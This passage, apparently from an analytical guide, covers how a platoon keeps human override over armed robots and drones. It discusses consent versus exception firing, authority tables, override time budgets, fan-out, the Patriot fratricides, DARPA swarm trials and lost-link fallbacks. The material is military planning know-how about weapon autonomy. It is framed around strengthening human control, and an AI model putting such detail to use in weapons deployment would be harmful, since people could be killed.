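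Across all versions, operators let drones destroy seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. The exception group made more of these errors than the two groups with intermediate levels of help, although it did best on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept what the computer does without looking for signs that it is wrong. They conclude that the exception version may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but better suited to reconnaissance.

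The evidence for that explanation is weak. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and too much trust in automatic firing cannot explain why the people who fired every weapon by hand also made more errors than the intermediate groups. Overload may explain more of the errors, since nearly all of them came in the busy sessions. Still, the result is a useful warning to planners that operators given a veto box and 30 seconds to use it may fail to veto.

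The better reason to require consent before a shot is that nobody can take the shot back. A camera drone that changes its search pattern without approval loses the platoon a few minutes at most, so exception suits it. Driving falls in between, so a gun vehicle might choose its own detour on empty ground but need consent when soldiers on foot are nearby. Within the legal limits on such weapons, exception also suits fire against incoming drones, for the same reason it suits the Phalanx gun's fire against missiles. Robots should normally need no approval to brake or hold fire.

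The two methods can work side by side in one formation. On 15 October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four self-driving ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the vehicles to look, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (商傳媒, 2026). The lead vehicle identified a possible target, stopped and waited for instructions. Two others moved up to cover it, and a person then fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes robots that can hunt targets and coordinate attacks. That is accurate for the searching and driving, but a human "has to approve any type of engagement", according to a quote in *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* (Tom's Hardware). DARPA planned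 another test in December to hear from soldiers who had used the vehicles.

### Changing the level of autonomy during the task

A platoon may want its vehicles to drive themselves on the approach but wait for an operator's input at every corner near the buildings. Designs that allow such changes have adjustable autonomy. The operator, the robot or a program that monitors the operator can trigger the change, and each option has a different weakness.

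*Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a design for disaster relief in which the software requests a decision from the operator when a route's estimated chance of safe crossing falls below a limit the operator has set. The software divides the map into squares, estimates the chance of crossing each one safely, and multiplies those chances to get the figure for the whole route. Ten squares at 99% each give about 90%, which would trigger a request if the limit were 95%. The operator can also switch to full manual control at any time. This part of the system was still being built in 2017, so there were no results to show how well the requests worked.

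Multiplying is correct only if the squares are independent, but heavy rain may turn all ten to mud at once. A more basic problem is that the software requests help when its own estimate is low, yet a robot that misidentifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle may report high confidence. An operator who waits for requests will miss the errors that most need an override.

Triggers based on the operator have a different drawback. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of people working with drone swarms, discusses systems that estimate mental load, for instance from brain signals, and move tasks to the machine when the load is high. This could help an exhausted drone operator, but it would also give the machines more freedom in the most confused minutes of a fight, when the operator may not notice the change. Longo warns that operators can remain formally responsible while losing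 the practical means to interrupt, and that the blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest the system.

The platoon could sensibly let software lower a robot's autonomy by itself but require a person's agreement to raise it. Even lowering autonomy creates work, since three vehicles that drop to manual driving together need three free drivers. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team should write down in advance the conditions under which autonomy changes, especially if the system triggers the change at a numerical threshold. In one of their examples, a robot watching a building meets a civilian who needs help to get away, and it should let a human teammate choose between the two tasks. Draper and colleagues recommend something similar, with the operator delegating tasks under "contracts" that limit what the computer may do.

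Such a contract should name each function separately, so that an order would read "vehicle 2, driving to manual, gun unchanged". *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejects fixed levels of autonomy because one machine can be at several levels at once. Setting each function separately can cause confusion, however. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites a simulation in which people did better when two closely linked tasks had the same level of automation. A crew could reasonably keep route planning and driving at the same level and treat the gun separately.

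### Who holds which power

The Defense Science Board's framework is a starting point for dividing authority. In it, the vehicle operator controls movement, sensors and communications. The section leader, who in the platoon is a sergeant directing several robots, plans tasks and coordinates the vehicles. The commander assesses the whole situation and handles contingencies. This suggests that an operator can veto, pause or take over one vehicle, a section leader can change tasks and areas, and the platoon leader decides when the whole formation stops and restarts.

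In an emergency, a rifleman who sees a gun vehicle rolling towards the squad's ditch cannot wait for the platoon leader to receive a message and reply. More people should therefore be allowed to stop a vehicle than to restart it. Any soldier in danger might stop the nearest vehicle with a hand-held switch, but only its driver could move it again, after checking with that soldier. A frightened or mistaken soldier can halt a vehicle at a bad moment, so the switch should work on only one vehicle, at short range.

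The leader of a neighbouring unit needs a similar but smaller power. That leader should be able to halt robots that cross into the unit's ground, because the platoon may not know who is there. But only the platoon should give those robots new tasks, since the neighbour does not know what a robot was covering or how much battery it has left.

Many of these roles merge as formations grow. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automated operations, describes DARPA trials in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of them without communications or satellite positioning. Instead of piloting, the commander sets goals and limits, handles exceptions and authorises actions. This leaves no pilot to catch a mistake, and losing the commander affects every aircraft at once.

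### Handing a robot to another station

Crews hand over control when a shift ends, when a robot drives out of range or when an operator has too much to do. Draper and colleagues call these handovers one of the most complex and risky phases of operating unmanned vehicles, particularly between stations of different types. They advise crews to agree on the procedure while planning the mission, test it beforehand, put it on a checklist and train for it repeatedly. The person taking over should understand the situation at least as well as the person handing over, and well enough to predict what will happen next. Porat and colleagues add that switching between tasks or video feeds can disorient operators and make their responses slower and less accurate.

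For a gun vehicle, a handover might go like this:

1. The driver stops the vehicle behind cover and the gunner makes the gun safe.
2. The new station connects and checks that its software, map and control settings match.
3. The driver reports the vehicle's position, task, limits, battery and ammunition, and where friendly soldiers are. The new driver repeats this back.
4. The old station releases control, the new one accepts it, and the vehicle confirms which station it now obeys.
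5. The new driver tests the brakes before moving off.

The settings matter because the throttle at the new station may be in a different position, which could make the vehicle lurch forward as soon as control passes. If the vehicle sends no confirmation, the old station keeps control. A crew under fire will not manage all five steps, so the checklist needs a short version, perhaps to stop the vehicle, make the gun safe and confirm the handover. A tired operator may be better off keeping the robot for ten more minutes than handing it over in the middle of a fight.

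### Conflicting orders and missing leaders

Two people will sooner or later give one robot opposite orders. Radio delays make it dangerous for the robot to obey whichever order arrives last. Suppose the platoon leader sends "advance" through a relay at 10:02:00, and the section leader, who has seen a soldier in the way, sends "halt" at 10:02:05. The halt arrives at 10:02:06 and the advance at 10:02:08, so a robot following this rule drives at the soldier. Time stamps fix this case by letting the robot obey the order sent last, but they don't help if the platoon leader, who hasn't seen the soldier, sends "advance" at 10:02:06.

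Obeying the higher rank has the same weakness, because the senior person is often further away and has older information. A safer rule is that a halt or hold-fire order, whoever gives it, overrides any order to move or shoot until a named person lifts it. For everything else, each robot has one controller at a time, and a superior who wants something different tells the controller. But a vehicle halted across the only road out may be in more danger than one that keeps going, so the person who can lift the halt must be easy to reach.

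The platoon also needs a line of succession. For example, if a driver does not answer two calls within 20 seconds, the gunner takes the power to halt the vehicle and the section leader finds a new driver. The power to halt can pass at once because it takes little knowledge to use, but the power to approve fire should pass only after the successor confirms that they have seen the current tactical picture and know where friendly soldiers are, and the gun should not fire until then.

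A leader who has lost radio contact is harder to replace than a dead one, because they may still be giving orders and may come back. If the platoon leader reappears after ten minutes and resumes control, two people will be directing the same robots, so a returning leader should request control, as in any other handover. If an operator and their tablet are both missing, the enemy may have the tablet, so the successor must lock it out of the network before doing anything else with the robots.

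### Keeping the enemy out of the override

Anyone who can imitate an override can use it. In 2012 the Defense Science Board named jamming and cyber-attack as weak points of unmanned systems, and noted that most experience with these systems came from places where the enemy could do little of either. A false "advance" could send a vehicle into friendly soldiers, and even a false "stop" could halt the whole formation in the open, exposed to enemy fire.

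Authentication lets a robot check that an order comes from an authorised station. Generally, the station and the robot share a secret key or hold matching ones. The station uses its key to calculate a short code from the message, and the robot rejects the message if the code does not match. Each message also carries a running number, so the robot can reject a genuine stop order that an enemy has recorded and rebroadcast. Authentication does not prevent an enemy from jamming the signal so that orders never arrive, or from sending orders with a working tablet.

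The calculation usually takes a small fraction of a second, but people take longer. A vehicle at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres while its driver types a six-second passcode. Finding a second person to confirm may take 20 seconds, in which time the vehicle covers 111 metres. Draper and colleagues note that a new station may need its own encryption equipment, so handing over control can take even longer.

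Crews should therefore complete the slow login before the operation. A driver can then stop the vehicle with one press, while the equipment checks the code automatically. Firing can require a further human step, since a delay there is less likely to hurt the wrong person. A large red button on the vehicle needs no radio or code, but an enemy soldier can press it too, so it suits a supply vehicle behind the ridge better than a gun vehicle at the farmhouse.

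### An authority table for the platoon

The platoon leader can put these decisions on one page, like the one below for the attack on the farm. Its time limits are examples that a unit would have to test.

| Action | Who may order it | Who may stop it | Signal to stop | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun vehicle follows its set route | Driver | Driver, gunner, section leader, any soldier in its path | Halt key or hand-held switch | Goes on to the next waypoint, then halts |
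| Gun vehicle leaves its route | Section leader | The same people | Halt key or hand-held switch | Stays on the route |
| Gun vehicle fires at a ground target | Gunner, after the platoon leader permits fire | Gunner, section leader, platoon leader | Trigger release or "cease fire" by radio | Does not fire |
| Gun vehicle fires at attacking drones | Platoon leader sets the limits, gunner supervises | Gunner, section leader, platoon leader | Hold-fire key or "cease fire" by radio | Fires, but only while the gunner's link works |
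| Loitering munition attacks a selected vehicle | Its operator, with the platoon leader's approval | Operator, platoon leader | Abort key | Does not start the attack |
| Camera drone changes its search area | Drone operator or the drone's software | Drone operator, section leader | Veto key | Changes area after 10 seconds |
| Four-legged robot enters a room | Its operator | Operator, leader of the squad behind it | Release of the control stick or a shout | Waits at the door |
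| Vehicle passes to another station | Section leader | Either driver | "No" from either driver | The old station keeps control |
| Whole formation halts and holds fire | Platoon leader or section leader | Only the platoon leader or a named deputy may lift it | Coded "resume" message | Stays halted |

The platoon should try the table on a bad case before using it. Suppose a shell splinter kills the driver of the left-hand gun vehicle while the vehicle is following its route. By default, the vehicle continues to the next waypoint, 60 metres on, and halts there. The gunner could stop it sooner and can still shoot, so that side of the house stays covered. The section leader needs another driver, but 14 of the platoon's 18 soldiers are already running robots. The nearest candidate is steering a four-legged robot. If that soldier lets go of the controls, the robot will wait at its door, and the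 squad behind it will have to enter the next room without a robot in front.

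## Work out whether a person can step in in time

The authority table gives the driver of each gun vehicle a halt key, which is useful only if the driver can press it before the vehicle does something irreversible. A planner can check this with a time budget, which compares the seconds an override takes with the seconds available. The arithmetic is easy, but realistic figures for how long people take are hard to find.

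### Seconds needed and seconds left

An operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening and decide what to do. The order then has to travel to the robot, and the robot has to carry it out.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A gun vehicle takes a wrong turn and drives at 20 kilometres an hour towards the ditch where the lead squad is lying, 67 metres away. It will arrive in 12 seconds. The driver is listening to a radio message and takes 5 seconds to notice. Working out where the vehicle is and who is in front of it takes another 8, and choosing between steering away and halting takes 4. The order needs 1 second to pass through the relay drone, and the vehicle needs 2 to brake:

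5 + 8 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 20 seconds

The driver is still working out what the screen shows when the vehicle reaches the ditch. The halt key and the link both work, and the driver has the authority to use them, but the override fails because it comes 8 seconds too late.

The deadline for a person to step in depends on the action. For a gun, it is the moment of firing. A loitering munition that dives from 600 metres at 50 metres per second hits after 12 seconds, but if it needs 3 seconds to pull out of the dive, the abort order must arrive within 9 seconds. The planner should count those 3 seconds only once, either as time to execute the order or as an earlier deadline.

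The platoon could shorten some parts of the budget for its gun vehicle:

| Part | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 s | 2 s | An alarm sounds when the vehicle leaves its route |
| Understand | 8 s | 4 s | The map shows friendly soldiers beside the vehicle |
| Decide | 4 s | 1 s | A standing rule to halt first if soldiers may be in the path |
| Send | 1 s | 1 s | Nothing, because the relay sets the delay |
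| Execute | 2 s | 2 s | Nothing, at this speed |
| Total | 20 s | 10 s | |

That leaves a margin of 2 seconds, which is easy to lose. Drivers soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off at every pothole, and the map helps only if it shows the soldiers' current positions. The time needed to understand the situation is often the hardest to shorten. Draper and colleagues warn of a "keyhole perspective", in which a narrow video channel or incomplete sensor coverage leaves a remote operator with too small a view to judge correctly.

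Slowing the vehicle may be easier than speeding up the driver's response. At 10 kilometres an hour the vehicle takes 24 seconds to reach the ditch, so even the slow driver would stop it in time. It would also be in the open for twice as long, so the platoon might lower the speed only on the stretch near the squad. Someone else may also be able to stop the vehicle faster. A soldier in the ditch who sees it coming and holds a stop switch might need 2 seconds to notice, 1 to understand and 1 to decide. Braking adds 2 seconds, for a total of 6.

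For a halt, the driver can also press the key first and work out the situation afterwards. Removing the 8 seconds for understanding and using the standing rule cuts the original budget to 9 seconds, but some halts will be unnecessary. The driver should not act first in a takeover or when setting a new route, because a driver who steers without knowing where the soldiers are may drive into them.

Planners should avoid average times. If a driver usually needs 10 seconds to step in but needs 15 one time in ten, a plan based on the average will let the vehicle reach the ditch on those slower occasions. A safer figure is the time that nearly every crew achieves when tired, busy and not expecting a fault.

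### Would five seconds be enough?

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would exempt defensive systems that must act without delay.

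ARI bases the figure on research about how fast people make sense of a scene. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, and extra time adds little after that. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, and the other concerned aids for telling friend from foe. The figures may be too low for a gunner viewing a grainy image sent through a relay.

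In the platoon's example, all five seconds would pass before the driver had noticed anything. Even the improved budget totals ten seconds. Overriding a gun takes less time because there is no vehicle to stop. A gunner who is already watching the right screen might need one second to notice, three to understand and one to decide, plus half a second each for the link and the gun. That adds up to six seconds, which is still more than the five available. If the gunner supervises three guns and all three pick targets at the same time, there are less than two seconds for each.

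The proposal would therefore depend heavily on when the five seconds start. If they start when the weapon picks a target, the operator has to notice, understand and decide within that time. If they start once the operator has confirmed seeing the target, five seconds may be enough for the decision.

What happens when the time to intervene runs out also matters. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the norm, which suggests management by consent, where the weapon fires only if a person approves. But a minimum delay alone would also allow management by exception, where the weapon fires after five seconds unless someone objects.

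ARI itself gives a reason to doubt the five-second figure. It argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless, because the operator cannot process and override a recommendation in that time. ARI defends the figure as a minimum, meant to rule out windows in which judgment is impossible, and says that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The rule could do some good, since it would force somebody to justify a one-second window. A planner who has met the minimum still has to work out the time budget.

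### The Patriot shootdowns

The ten-second figure comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defence missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot can track and engage targets automatically while a crew supervises. It classified the first aircraft, a British Tornado, as an incoming missile, and both airmen died. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The crew was there to catch such a mistake, but ten seconds is half the time the slow driver needs to stop a gun vehicle.

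The Army then tried to give people back control by having crews keep the launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody took a deliberate step. During a later alert, a tactical director, the officer supervising the engagement, ordered the launchers to ready status. The director meant only to prepare, but the system then engaged automatically, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. ARI quotes the researcher John Hawley, who wrote that the director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it "in the heat of impending action".

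More time to veto an attack might not have been enough to prevent the second shootdown, because the director never meant to start one. The safeguard required a human action, but that action had two effects, and the person who took it intended only one of them.

The same trap could exist in the platoon's authority table, where a coded "resume" message ends a halt of the whole formation. If a gun still holds a target from before the halt, "resume" might both start the vehicle moving and let the gun fire. The software should therefore delete stored targets when it receives a hold-fire order, and permission to fire should require a separate message. The platoon should check every command that sounds harmless, such as "ready" or "continue", for a similar second effect.

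ARI treats the shootdowns as part of a pattern in which supervisors come to approve what the machine proposes. Two cases cannot show how common this is, since a successful veto would rarely lead to an investigation. But they show that trained crews with the power to intervene can fail in two quite different ways in the same war.

### Supervisors who have lost the thread

Automation bias makes an operator slow to doubt the machine. A related problem is loss of situation awareness, in which the operator no longer knows what the machine is doing or why. Both lengthen the first two parts of the time budget. ARI also cites research finding that automation bias gets worse as time gets shorter, so an operator with half the time may also make a worse decision.

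Researchers have pooled 18 experiments, from fields such as aviation and process control, that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment by how much the machine did and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. When the automation worked, versions with more of it tended to have better performance (an average correlation of 0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those versions tended to have worse performance (−0.34). More automation also tended to go with poorer awareness (−0.29), though the results varied widely. One of the 18, the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, found no significant effect on awareness.

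The trade-off looked sharpest between machines that only analyse information and machines that also choose the action. Across six experiments that compared the two, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Also, most of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

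*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) disputes that the result applies to experts. Its test of experienced operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator did not find the predicted trade-off. Defenders of the pooled analysis replied that features of the simulation and its measures limit what the test can prove. A platoon's robot operators have more training than students, but probably far less practice on their system than reactor operators have on theirs. It seems prudent to plan as if the effect were real.

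One way to do so is to leave the operator some of the choices. The operator might pick each new waypoint instead of watching the vehicle pick its own, and so would know where the vehicle was heading when something went wrong. This also slows the loss of manual skill. Draper and colleagues argue that operators who rely almost fully on automation will inevitably be overloaded when something abnormal occurs. But every choice left to the operator takes up attention, which limits how many robots one person can handle.

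### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can supervise effectively. A common formula estimates it:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls too far. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator spends on it at each visit. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and each visit takes 15, the operator can visit four others before the first needs attention again, so the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5.

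Visits often include waiting. If waiting adds 10 seconds to each visit, perhaps because the video loads slowly, each visit takes 25 seconds and the fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, or about 3 robots. Giving the operator a faster tablet might therefore help the platoon as much as using a more capable robot.

A driver who steers a gun vehicle the whole time cannot neglect it, so NT is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of 1. For one operator to run four robots, as the head of the Army's robot programme wanted in 2025, each robot must work alone for three times as long as a visit takes. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single limit applies everywhere, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and how the robots behave.

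Fan-out applies to robots that need help one at a time. An operator with five of them works through a 75-second cycle with no time to spare, so a 20-second radio call makes every later visit late. The delays are much longer if one event, such as smoke, jamming or a software fault, stops all five robots at once. The operator then reaches the last robot after 60 seconds and finishes with it after 75. If each robot were 12 seconds from an irreversible act, the operator would not finish with the first one in time.

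For emergencies, a planner can use a different calculation, dividing the time available by the time each override takes. If the operator has 45 seconds and each override takes 15, one person can deal with three robots. If there are only 12 seconds, the operator can't override any in time, and the platoon needs a single command that halts the whole group. One person should supervise no more robots than the lower of the two calculations allows, unless the group halt works reliably.

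### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes field trials about every six months, in which one team took its system to five urban training ranges over four years. The team wanted to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes another team's swarm, which was designed so that one person could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles.

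*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the second team's two commanders during the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One commander at a time stood in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander started a prepared mission plan and then gave orders such as "survey this building". The software usually chose which vehicles would go. In the main sessions the swarm had 81 to 93 real drones and ground vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

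Adams and colleagues answer yes, without qualification, to the question in their title. Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. A program used these readings to estimate total workload every five seconds. Over 12 sessions, it classed 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) as overload.

The study is good evidence that a person can keep a large swarm busy without constant strain. It is weaker evidence about override, since nobody measured how fast a commander could stop a robot that was doing something wrong. Both commanders had helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017. Other people acted as safety spotters and changed batteries. The sensors could not measure visual load, probably a large part of the work in a headset, so the researchers estimated it using a model of one person supervising one drone. The robots found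 their targets by reading printed tags, so the commander did not have to judge whether a blurred figure was a soldier or a farmer. Robots inside buildings were out of contact, so no order to stop could have reached them. Adams told the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

The overload also came mostly when things were going wrong. The longest spell, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came while the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles. Later in that session the commander launched real drones in gusty wind, and some began to fall out of the sky almost at once. The display was not receiving their positions. The commander began ordering that type of drone home about six minutes after launch. In the terms used for the platoon, that is an override budget of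 about 360 seconds, and the commander spent most of it working out what was happening.

On another occasion the position reports ran at least half a minute late. The team kept giving orders anyway, and one commander later said, "We were flying blind." With a 30-second delay, the driver needs 50 seconds to halt the gun vehicle instead of 20, and at 20 kilometres an hour the vehicle is 167 metres from where the screen shows it. The tablet should show how old each position is, and the platoon should set an age beyond which the driver halts the vehicle.

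Both commanders found it tiring to select vehicles one by one. One said that whenever they could not leave the choice to the software, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for the larger task. This is a problem for override, because a commander has to select a particular robot to stop or correct it. The more robots a commander has, the more go unwatched during each correction.

On the final day the two commanders split the town between them and ran the swarm together. One reported less work than before, but the other reported more, partly because they had to tell a colleague about orders that might conflict and wondered whose order had caused something near the boundary. A second operator may ease the first operator's workload, but the planner should not assume that two people can handle twice as many robots.

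### More robots at once, and shorter orders

An operator's share of the formation can also change mid-task. If one operator is wounded, another may suddenly have twice as many drones. Hunt and colleagues tested such changes online with 34 people in two studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to report its colour and rate their workload.

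When the number of drones changed by two between clips, accuracy barely changed. When it rose by eight or more, people did worse than when they had already been watching the larger number, and several described feeling stressed or panicked. Small reductions felt easier, but people still tended to rate a clip as equally or more demanding if they had just watched a slightly larger group than if the number had stayed the same. The study reports no significance tests, and spotting a missing dot on a screen is very different from commanding armed robots. Still, the result suggests that an operator who takes over a colleague's robots should receive them one or two at a time while the others wait in a safe place, and that taking one robot away from an overloaded operator may not bring full relief immediately.

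Orders that leave more to the robot shorten each visit and so raise the fan-out. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) measured this in a virtual-reality game based on herding sheep. The 24 participants had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated agents into a pen. The agents took no orders and moved away from a robot helper, as sheep do from a dog. In one version participants steered the helper with a joystick. In the other they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" or "stop", and the helper worked out its own path.

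Participants penned about 20 agents with the buttons and 10 with the joystick, and reported less workload with the buttons. A loosely connected swarm was harder to herd with either version, but the advantage of the buttons was not reliably larger with that swarm. Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and 14 proposed a mixture of both when asked for their ideal controls. The game had flat ground and perfect visibility. It also had no delay between the controls and the helper, so it did not test either version over a slow link.

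In the game, "Stop" halts the helper at once, but the agents near it may keep moving away. A planner who supervises a group through one lead robot should therefore count the time until the last follower has stopped. If the lead vehicle stops in 2 seconds and the two behind it stop 3 seconds later, the last part of the time budget is 5 seconds.

### When stepping in makes things worse

A robot group can sometimes do better if the operator waits before giving another order, an effect swarm researchers call neglect benevolence. Each robot in a swarm adjusts to its neighbours, so the group needs time to settle after an order. If the next order arrives too early, the robots are still half-way through the last manoeuvre and have to start the new one from disordered positions.

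For example, six drones might need 30 seconds to spread out into a search line. After 20 seconds the operator sees a gap and orders the line to shift. If the drones then need another 30 seconds, the line is ready after 50 seconds, although the gap might have closed by itself after 30. An operator who corrects the line every 20 seconds could keep it from ever forming.

When dozens of vehicles set off together in the OFFSET trial, many blocked one another. The commanders normally waited while the vehicles planned new routes. On the day that senior visitors came to watch, the commander stepped in sooner, sending orders to clear the blockages and get the swarm moving, and the commander's estimated workload jumped. Adams and colleagues did not compare how fast the blockages cleared with and without these orders, so the trial shows that stepping in early took the commander more effort, but not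 whether it slowed the vehicles down. The herding game also suggests a downside to intervening, since people who controlled every movement of the helper did worse, but it tested how much they controlled rather than when.

None of this is a reason to delay an emergency stop. A driver who sees a vehicle heading for the squad should halt it, whether or not it has settled. The platoon can set up the tablet to let halt and hold-fire orders through at any time. For all other orders, the tablet can show a countdown after each one and prompt the operator to confirm the next if it is sent before the countdown ends.

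A group of robots that is still settling into formation can look just like one that has gone wrong, because in both cases the operator sees a gap in the line. The platoon can measure how long settling takes in training and add a margin, so that for a 30-second manoeuvre the operator steps in if the gap is still there after 40 seconds. If the robots could do irreversible harm within those 40 seconds, waiting is too dangerous, and the platoon should carry out the manoeuvre somewhere else or with fewer robots.

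## Set what the robots do when nobody can reach them

A time budget only helps if the order to stop arrives. If the relay drone crashes while the gun vehicles are beyond the ridge, no driver can halt them, and each vehicle runs its fallback behaviour. This is what a robot is programmed to do when it loses its link, its position or another function. The platoon leader has to choose it before the attack, because nobody can change it while the link is down. The rules on force cover whether a weapon may continue an attack while out of contact, but the unit mostly decides where the robot goes, how long it waits and what it erases.

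### What a cut-off robot can do

The simplest fallback is to hold, where the robot stops and waits. This suits a ground robot when the link will probably come back soon, because the crew knows roughly where to look. But the robot stops wherever it loses the signal. A gun vehicle that halts on the only track blocks the ambulance behind it, and a four-legged robot that stops in a doorway keeps the squad out of the room. The robot may also wait there for good, because it has stopped in a place with no signal. If the track behind it is clear, it can reverse 30 metres to the last spot where it had a link.

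Returning to its starting point saves the robot and any pictures it has recorded, so this fallback suits the reconnaissance drones. But an enemy who sees where a drone lands learns where the platoon's operators are. A drone flying straight home may also cross the squad's line of fire, and tired soldiers may shoot at any drone that comes towards them.

A meeting point avoids some of these problems. The platoon picks a place away from its own position, perhaps a hollow 400 metres behind the ridge, and robots that lose contact go there to be collected. The point may become unsuitable if the platoon moves on or the enemy takes the hollow. Drones that arrive together may collide, so each needs its own flying height.

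*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* describes such a plan for the RQ-7B Shadow, an American reconnaissance drone. The drone waits 15 seconds after losing its link, then flies straight to a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" and circles. If it still has no link after an hour, it cuts its engine and opens a parachute. The engine stops first so that it cannot damage the parachute, which works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground. Before launch, the crew has to load these instructions and choose a point where the drone can come down without hitting anyone.

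Some robots can finish the unarmed part of their task. A camera drone with four minutes of searching left might as well finish the search and bring back the pictures. This works if the task needs no human judgment and its result will still be useful later. Otherwise, a supply vehicle may deliver ammunition to a position the squad left ten minutes ago. A gun vehicle that drives on to the farmhouse with its gun locked is worse, because the soldiers behind it expect covering fire and will not get any.

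Following another robot by camera needs no radio or satellites, so it suits a column of vehicles. However, the follower copies the leader's mistakes, and it can lose the leader in dust or follow the wrong vehicle. If two vehicles that have lost contact each have orders to follow the other, neither will move.

A drone with a low battery has to land somewhere, and a ground robot can shut down to save power. A robot that has switched off its radio will not respond when the link comes back, so somebody has to walk to it, and the enemy may reach it first. A loitering munition usually cannot land safely, so it needs an empty area to crash in, and the platoon has to record that area as holding an unexploded warhead.

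The last option is for the robot to disable itself by locking its gun, erasing its encryption keys and maps, and perhaps destroying its electronics. This leaves a captured robot of little use, but it can happen by mistake. If the robot wipes itself whenever a sensor detects sudden tilting, for example, it will do so after rolling into a ditch. Erasing keys by mistake does little harm because the crew can reload them. Destroying the hardware is a more serious mistake, and an explosive charge would endanger the soldiers who come to recover the vehicle. The robot should also keep an encrypted copy of its records for investigators.

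One robot may need several of these fallbacks during a single attack. The platoon leader could order a gun vehicle to continue to its next waypoint if it loses contact on the open approach, but to halt at once if it loses contact within 100 metres of the squad.

### One gun vehicle, from dropout to regained contact

Radio links often drop out briefly, so a robot that starts its full fallback at every gap would get little done. Timers let it respond in stages as a gap lengthens. The values below are examples for a gun vehicle whose tablet normally sends it a message several times a second.

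| Time since the last valid message | State | Driving | Gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | In contact | Normal | Gunner controls it |
| 1 to 5 seconds | Brief dropout | Slows to 10 km/h and stays on its route | Cannot fire |
| 5 to 30 seconds | Suspected loss | Goes on to the next waypoint, halts, tries its backup radio | Cannot fire |
| 30 seconds to 10 minutes | Confirmed loss | Reverses up to 30 metres to look for a signal, then stays put | Locked |
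| 10 to 45 minutes | Withdrawal | Drives back along its own track to the meeting point | Locked |
| After 45 minutes, or with the battery below 15% | Shutdown | Parks beside the track, stops its motors, erases its keys | Locked |

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 kilometres an hour when the link fails, with the next waypoint 60 metres ahead. It covers almost 6 metres in the first second and the rest at half speed, so it halts at the waypoint after about 21 seconds, before the loss counts as confirmed. If the squad were lying 40 metres ahead, the vehicle would reach them in about 13 seconds, which is why the order needs the 100-metre exception.

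The withdrawal stage is dangerous because a vehicle that has stood still for ten minutes starts moving with nobody at the controls. Every soldier nearby has to know how long the timer runs. The hand-held stop switch still works at short range, so people beside the vehicle can still stop it if the driver can't. A vehicle that was already under a halt order when the link failed should skip the withdrawal and stay where it is.

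Contact that comes and goes causes further trouble. If every message restarted the clock, two seconds of signal every nine minutes would keep the vehicle from ever withdrawing, and it would sit there until its battery ran down. The vehicle should therefore count the link as restored only after, say, ten seconds of steady contact, and let the old timers run until then. During those ten seconds and afterwards it has several things to check before it accepts orders to move or shoot:

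1. The message comes from an authorised station. If the platoon locked out a captured tablet during the gap, the vehicle missed that message, so after a long loss it should also require a new key or confirmation from a second station.
2. The order is new. The vehicle discards anything sent before or during the gap, including orders that a relay stored and passed on late.
3. Its own condition is good enough. It reports its position and possible error, battery, damage and whether the gun is loaded.
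4. Its plan is current. The operator sends the latest boundaries, time limits and positions of friendly soldiers.
5. The operator states which fallback step to end and what to do next, and the vehicle repeats this back before it changes anything.

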